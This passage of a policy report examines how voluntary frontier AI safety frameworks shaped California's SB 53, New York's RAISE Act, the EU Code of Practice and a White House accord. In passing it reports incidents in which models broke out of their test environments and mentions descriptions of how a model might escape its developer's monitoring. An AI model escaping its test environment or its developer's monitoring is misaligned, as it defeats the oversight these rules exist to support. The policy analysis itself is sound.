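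Mistral is partly right. A company that publishes its weights can't stop customers from removing its safeguards, and the index has an indicator for preventing that. But the index also gives open developers some credit, because outside researchers can study their models in depth. A company that releases its models openly can still test them for dangerous abilities and publish a whistleblowing policy. Mistral also promised at the Seoul summit to publish a safety framework and hadn't done so.

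The transparency index further weakens Mistral's defence. IBM, which also releases open models, ranked first, while Mistral lost 37 points in a year and was in the bottom group. Customers can download Mistral's models but learn very little about how the company made them.

### Whether grades change what companies do

The institute makes recommendations to each company, so readers can check what each company had done about the winter 2025 recommendations by the next edition.

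| Recommendation in winter 2025 | Position in summer 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta should answer the survey | It did |
| Meta should sign the EU's code of practice for AI models | It still declined |
| Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud should publish safety frameworks | None had |
| Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud should publish whistleblowing policies | None had |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind should make their danger thresholds measurable | The institute asked all three again |
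| OpenAI and Google DeepMind should lobby less against state safety laws | Reviewers still found them fairly hostile to safety regulation |

The Future of Life Institute's best evidence that its index influences companies is on whistleblowing policies. In summer 2025, the institute found that only OpenAI had published its full policy, and only after journalists exposed restrictive clauses in its agreements with staff. By winter, Anthropic had described its own policy in the survey and promised to publish it soon, and by the next summer it had. The sequence suggests that the index helped, but Anthropic may also have been responding to the EU's code, which it signed and which recommends making such policies easy for staff to find, or to a California law protecting whistleblowers at AI companies.

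Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, reports that Tegmark also gave Google's openness about its whistleblowing policy as an example of progress. Google described the policy in the survey but still hadn't published it by summer 2026. Survey answers are weak evidence of whether the policy would work for a Google engineer who wants to report a danger.

The evidence that the index influenced published frameworks is weaker. The companies that expanded theirs in 2026 also faced legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. The Chinese companies, for which the institute's recommendation stood out more from other pressures, published no frameworks. Anthropic dropped its general pause commitment less than three months after the winter edition, even though the reviewers were bound to dislike the change.

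Tegmark told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that taking part "shows that they care". He may know of discussions that outsiders don't, but the response rate is modest evidence for his claims. Five companies answered in each of the last two editions, though Meta joined and xAI dropped out between them. The share that answered fell from 63% to 56% because the index had added Mistral.

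Meta and xAI are useful to compare because they had similar scores in winter 2025, at 1.10 and 1.17. Meta then answered the survey, published a more detailed framework and promised to publish a description of how its models should behave. It rose from sixth place to fourth, though its score increased by only 0.22 points. The timing is consistent with Meta responding to the institute's recommendations, but Meta had also reshuffled its leadership, and the reviewers noticed a change of attitude afterwards. Part of the gain may be a reward for cooperating with the graders.

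xAI's fall from fourth to seventh was a much larger change, of 0.52 points. It had received the same D as Meta and the same sort of advice, and it responded by doing worse in four of the six domains. Embarrassment evidently has little effect on a company whose owners and customers don't mind a bad grade.

There is better evidence that scorecards affect disclosure. For the 2024 edition of the transparency index, every company also scored in 2023 published something new, and companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Much of this information appeared in reports that companies prepared specifically for the index, so the index very likely caused the disclosures. But the gains didn't last. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's score fell by 14 points and Meta's by 29.

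*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* suggests one reason. The five Frontier Model Forum members it covers all finished in the middle, perhaps because large companies want to avoid the embarrassment of coming last but gain little from coming first. If so, a scorecard can bring a careless company up to the average without giving the leaders much reason to improve.

The White House study doesn't show whether the commitments changed what companies do, because Wang and colleagues didn't measure what the companies were doing before July 2023. They cite Kogen's research on an older scorecard that rates technology companies on users' rights. Kogen found that the scorecard gave campaigners clear, newsworthy information they could use. The AI scorecards may also work indirectly, by showing legislators and journalists what companies aren't doing. The transparency index's researchers say its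 first edition contributed to the EU's disclosure rules for general-purpose AI models, which are harder for companies to ignore than a low score.

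## How voluntary frameworks became legal requirements

A low grade on a scorecard does little to a company beyond embarrassing it, and xAI seems able to tolerate that. A legal duty is harder to ignore. Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can seek fines if they don't. New York's version takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the EU has had similar duties since August 2025.

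### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts toward this total. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which also had more than $500 million in combined revenue with their affiliates in the previous year.

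A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without real human oversight, or evading control.

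The framework must describe how the company approaches ten topics, including how it sets capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies when a model passes one, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risks of models that only its own staff use.

Besides reporting serious incidents, the company has two regular reporting duties. With each new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders were involved. It can do this in a system card. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models.

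The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that barely qualifies as large, and a negligible share of Google's.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a much stronger bill than the one that later became law. It included mandatory third-party audits, shutdown mechanisms and liability for catastrophic harm, according to Lawfare. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended an approach it called "trust but verify", and SB 53 followed that September. The California Assembly analysis described SB 53 as "very light-touch". An earlier draft would have let the attorney general update the law's main definitions, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the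 final version leaves this to the legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature also began with a tougher bill. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which passed that June, would have banned large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Developers would have had to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat their safety tests. Fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

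Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, only after the legislature agreed to change it. She had objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her objection was fair, because the bill didn't define an unreasonable risk. The final law resolved this by dropping the ban rather than defining the term.

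Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* uses California's definitions of a frontier model and a large developer, and lists the same ten topics in almost the same words. It cuts the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the original amounts.

New York's law is still stricter than California's in some ways. A framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic, whereas California requires only a description of the company's approach. Large developers also have to file a statement of who owns them and pay for a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which will run the scheme. That office can write further rules, including new reporting requirements, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). This could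 be the most important difference, because the office could tighten the requirements without a new law.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and it sets no minimum revenue for companies. The Act's provisions on this are short, so the EU had independent experts draft a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, with a chapter on safety and security that explains how to comply.

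A company that signs the Code must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria, as Stelling and colleagues explain. It also gives the office a report on each model. The public sees less than in California, because signatories need only publish summaries, and only where this helps assess or reduce the risks.

Companies that don't sign must still meet the duties in the Act. Meta refused to sign, so it must show in some other way that it complies. The duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These fines are a much more serious threat than anything in the American laws, though the Commission has had the power to impose them for only four months.

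### What the rules kept and what they left out

Most of the main ideas in these rules appeared earlier in voluntary texts.

| Element | Earlier voluntary version | California and New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | METR's 2023 proposal and company policies | The company describes its own | The company defines its own levels of risk |
| Weight security | RAND's SL1 to SL5 | The company describes its practices; no minimum level | The company names the attackers it aims to withstand |
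| Outside evaluation | METR's proposal and the Partnership on AI's Guidance | The company describes how it uses outsiders; no duty to hire any | Required, with exceptions |
| Governance roles | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | The company describes its internal governance; no required post | The company assigns responsibility for risk |
| Reports on new models | System cards | Required, in public | Required, mainly for the AI Office |
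| Duty to pause | METR's proposal and Anthropic's policy until February 2026 | Left out | The company goes ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable |

The state legislatures acknowledged where they got the idea. In its findings, the California Legislature wrote that the major developers had already made such frameworks "an industry best practice", but that some weren't reporting enough. New York repeated this almost word for word. This is better evidence of influence than exists for most voluntary frameworks, because the timing fits and lawmakers named company frameworks as a model. It is weaker evidence that any particular think tank influenced the laws, because neither law mentions METR or RAND, and lawmakers could have found capability thresholds in several companies' policies.

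The states mostly left out the parts that would force a company to do something expensive. Both state laws require a company to describe how it reviews its safeguards before it decides to release a model, but neither requires it to hold the model back if the safeguards are poor. The EU's rule about acceptable risk comes closer, but the company sets the criteria for what is acceptable, subject to the AI Office's supervision.

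### Fines for breaking a company's own framework

SB 53 has one unusually forceful provision, under which a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" can face the same $1 million penalty as one that never published a framework. New York copied this rule too.

Suppose Corvid, the imaginary developer, has promised in its framework to give outside testers ten working days with every new model. If it launches on the eighth day, the attorney general can sue, even though no California law mentions ten days. In effect, Corvid's promise has become a regulation that applies only to Corvid. Likewise, California doesn't require a pause commitment, but a company that put one in its framework and then ignored it would be breaking the law.

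Corvid's rival has promised only to allow "appropriate" time for outside testing "where feasible", so it can probably give its testers two days without being fined. Corvid risks a fine for giving them eight. Its lawyers will recommend the rival's wording because it carries less legal risk.

Companies' frameworks were already vague before SB 53 took effect, as the grades from Stelling and colleagues showed, but the law gives companies a new reason to keep them vague. The researchers noted that it remains legally unclear what would count as violating a framework, and concluded that the frameworks worked better as tools for companies to improve their own risk management than as promises outsiders could enforce.

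A company can also change its framework, but SB 53 requires it to publish any material change, and a justification for it, within 30 days. This seems to allow Corvid to drop the ten-day promise, launch the next day and tell the public three weeks later. The rule still improves on the voluntary system, because large companies now have to explain such changes. Stelling and colleagues had complained that companies sometimes weakened their commitments without explaining why.

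Companies also have reasons to write specific frameworks. New York requires detail, which should make the vaguest frameworks risky there, particularly if the new office writes rules defining "in detail". Companies that want business customers or a good grade from the Future of Life Institute have some reason to be specific. And because the fine is so small, a company might care more about the embarrassment of a lawsuit, in which case it may also want to avoid the embarrassment of an obviously empty framework. Even so, a regulator that wants precise promises would do better to set a minimum standard than to punish only the companies that set one for themselves.

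### Anthropic's two frameworks

Williams and Freund note in a footnote that Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

A company can reasonably want separate documents for its legal obligations and its goals. If every sentence of Anthropic's scaling policy could lead to a fine, lawyers would have to approve every sentence, and the company might stop setting goals it could miss, even though its public list of safety goals is supposed to be ambitious.

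But the split also means that Anthropic could break a promise in its scaling policy without necessarily violating its "own frontier AI framework" in the legal sense. If other companies make the same split, SB 53 will enforce only the minimum that each company's lawyers are comfortable with, and the more ambitious commitments will remain voluntary, as they were in 2023.

The attorney general might have two ways around this. The law defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. The scaling policy fits that description fairly well, so a court might decide it counts as a framework too. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. If Anthropic publicly claimed to have followed its scaling policy and knew it hadn't, the state could sue over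 the claim. The state would have a weaker case if Anthropic admitted breaking the policy.

### SB 53's first year

The Carnegie Endowment published the most substantial study of SB 53 so far in November 2026. Ziosi and colleagues describe the law as a response to an "evidence dilemma". If lawmakers act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, people may get hurt. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better laws later. A year earlier, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) had also called it a blueprint for transparency measures that generate evidence.

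The legal requirements have produced little that the public can see. Companies have published their frameworks, and several expanded theirs as the legal deadlines approached. The quarterly summaries on internal models are confidential, and the law exempts them from California's public records act. From 2027 the state has to publish annual reports on incidents and whistleblowing, but it doesn't have to publish anything about the summaries. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many companies have filed their summaries on time or how long the summaries are.

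Williams and Freund think the contents of Anthropic's public Risk Reports broadly match what SB 53 requires in the summaries, so the reports may indicate what Anthropic sends. They don't show what other companies send.

The summaries are kept secret because a description of how a model might escape its developer's monitoring would be useful to attackers and competitors. But they probably contain the most valuable new information that SB 53 produces, because they concern models the public has never used. Publishing a yearly count of the summaries, with the names of the companies that filed them, would reveal nothing dangerous.

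The Carnegie contributors describe "trust but verify" as letting companies design their own safety practices while giving government the power to check their claims. SB 53 does the first much better than the second. It gives no agency the power to enter a company, test a model or order an audit. The attorney general can sue and could then demand evidence in court, and a company that redacts a published document has to keep the full version for five years. Otherwise, the state mostly depends on companies to be honest and on employees to speak up when they aren't.

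The new whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trained the model and noticed something alarming would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Ziosi and the other contributors conclude that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also treat some basic questions as still open, such as which companies the law should cover and how detailed a framework should be.

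After working on the study, some contributors moved to organisations with a stake in its findings. One writer now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' filings. Another works at Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. The study benefits from their expertise, but evidently few people understand this law.

California doesn't appear to have sued any company under SB 53 yet. Its November lawsuit against OpenAI uses a different law. SB 53 may still matter in court, since a class action over the Hugging Face hack also refers to it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said in February that it was too soon to judge the law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). That was fair after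 one month, but the lack of public evidence after eleven months is starting to be significant.

### California's plans for outside checks

In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. Auditors who check compliance with state law will have to register, and they can't audit a company if they have an interest that would impair their objectivity. Nobody can work on an audit if they were materially responsible for its subject within the previous 12 months. The state will also offer voluntary credentials to organisations that verify AI safety.

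California has regulated these auditors without creating much demand for audits. No company has to hire one, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* points out, although an audit may help a company that is later sued.

Newsom moved towards creating that demand nine days later. He ordered state agencies to consider whether auditors should work inside frontier companies and whether outsiders should verify the frameworks, model reports and risk assessments, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. The recommendations, released on 18 November, call for the state to set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and have the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its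 own successors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

These recommendations would become law only if the legislature passed them. They revive much of what Newsom vetoed in 2024 and go further in some respects. They came only after a series of incidents in which models broke out of their test environments.

### The White House's Joint Commitment

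The federal government has stayed with voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Microsoft and Amazon weren't among the signatories. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of checks:

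1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. This includes making sure that they don't hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same things.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

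The accord addresses governance, where most companies' own frameworks fell furthest short of the best practice among their peers. If all six signatories set up these four layers and let them work, the accord could change more inside the companies than SB 53 has.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties and no agency to supervise it, so nobody can make companies comply. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* adds that it doesn't define an independent auditor, set out what the auditor should test, or require anyone to publish the results. A company could hire a friendly consultant, keep an unfavourable report secret, and still truthfully say it had been audited.

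Not all of the deadlines the White House announced on 3 December are firm. Each company is to hire its auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls by the end of the month. But it only "will aim" to have its board committee meet by 31 January 2027, as quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that no date has been set for the auditors to finish their work.

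The first deadline is easy to meet because a company only has to sign a contract. Anthropic may have little left to do, since METR and Accenture were already evaluating it before the White House set the date. The deadline will matter more at a company like xAI, which got an F for governance in the latest AI Safety Index. The companies will also choose their auditors before California offers any credentials, as the state isn't due to publish its criteria for verification organisations until May 2027.

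State law might give the accord some force anyway. If a large developer made a materially false public claim that an independent auditor had approved its controls for catastrophic risks, California could treat the claim as a violation of SB 53. The law would penalize the false claim rather than the lack of an audit, but it would make publicizing a purely cosmetic audit somewhat riskier.

Supporters see the accord's flexibility as a strength. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes it as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but notes that it leaves questions unanswered. Duball reports that Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the risks. The signatories themselves wrote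 near the end of the accord that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

### Plans in Australia and Congress

Australia plans to legislate without a voluntary stage. Under the proposals it announced on 10 November 2026, frontier companies would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents, publish safety frameworks and keep up with new standards. The duty to allow evaluation goes beyond SB 53, under which companies only have to describe how they use outside evaluators. But Piper Alderman notes that the government hasn't published a draft law, announced a starting date or decided which companies count as frontier companies.

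*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three major bills that members of the US Congress had put forward by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the most direct, since developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause. The bills' prospects look poor for now, because Trump opposes federal legislation and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, has called the House's earlier proposals obsolete and a consensus "elusive", according to Duball.

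### Whether voluntary frameworks helped or delayed the law

There is a strong case that voluntary frameworks shaped the content of the laws. In 2023, METR hoped that company policies would serve as practice for regulation, and to a large extent they did. California's lawmakers had several existing examples to work from when deciding what a safety framework should contain. They could also answer the objection that the duties were impossible, because the main companies had already taken on most of them. Williams and Freund credit the frameworks with laying a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU.

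California dropped mandatory audits and liability from its stronger bill, and New York dropped its ban on unreasonably dangerous releases. The laws that passed in both states mostly require companies to document what they do. Critics could argue that the voluntary frameworks weakened these laws by offering governors an easier alternative.

That probably blames the frameworks too much. The bills were weakened after governors objected to them, and in California the technology industry had lobbied against SB 1047. They would have objected even if no company had a framework. Without the frameworks, Newsom might have had nothing moderate to sign, and California might still have no law. A legislature with no voluntary system to copy might have fought harder for its own standards, but the history of American technology regulation doesn't make this seem likely.

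The complaint that voluntary commitments delay legislation is more convincing at the federal level. When the White House announced its first set of commitments in July 2023, it also said it would pursue bipartisan legislation (Biden-Harris Administration, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). More than three years later, Congress hasn't passed a law on frontier safety, and a different president has announced a new set of voluntary commitments. The first set may not have caused the delay, since Congress is slow to pass most legislation, but each new set allows a president to say that something has been done.

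A voluntary framework seems to help legislation most when lawmakers treat it as a draft, as California's lawmakers did when they wrote that the existing frameworks weren't good enough. The Joint Commitment could also serve as a draft. A bill that required its four layers, defined "independent auditor" and required the results to be sent to a regulator would be short, and six of the largest AI companies would find it awkward to oppose.
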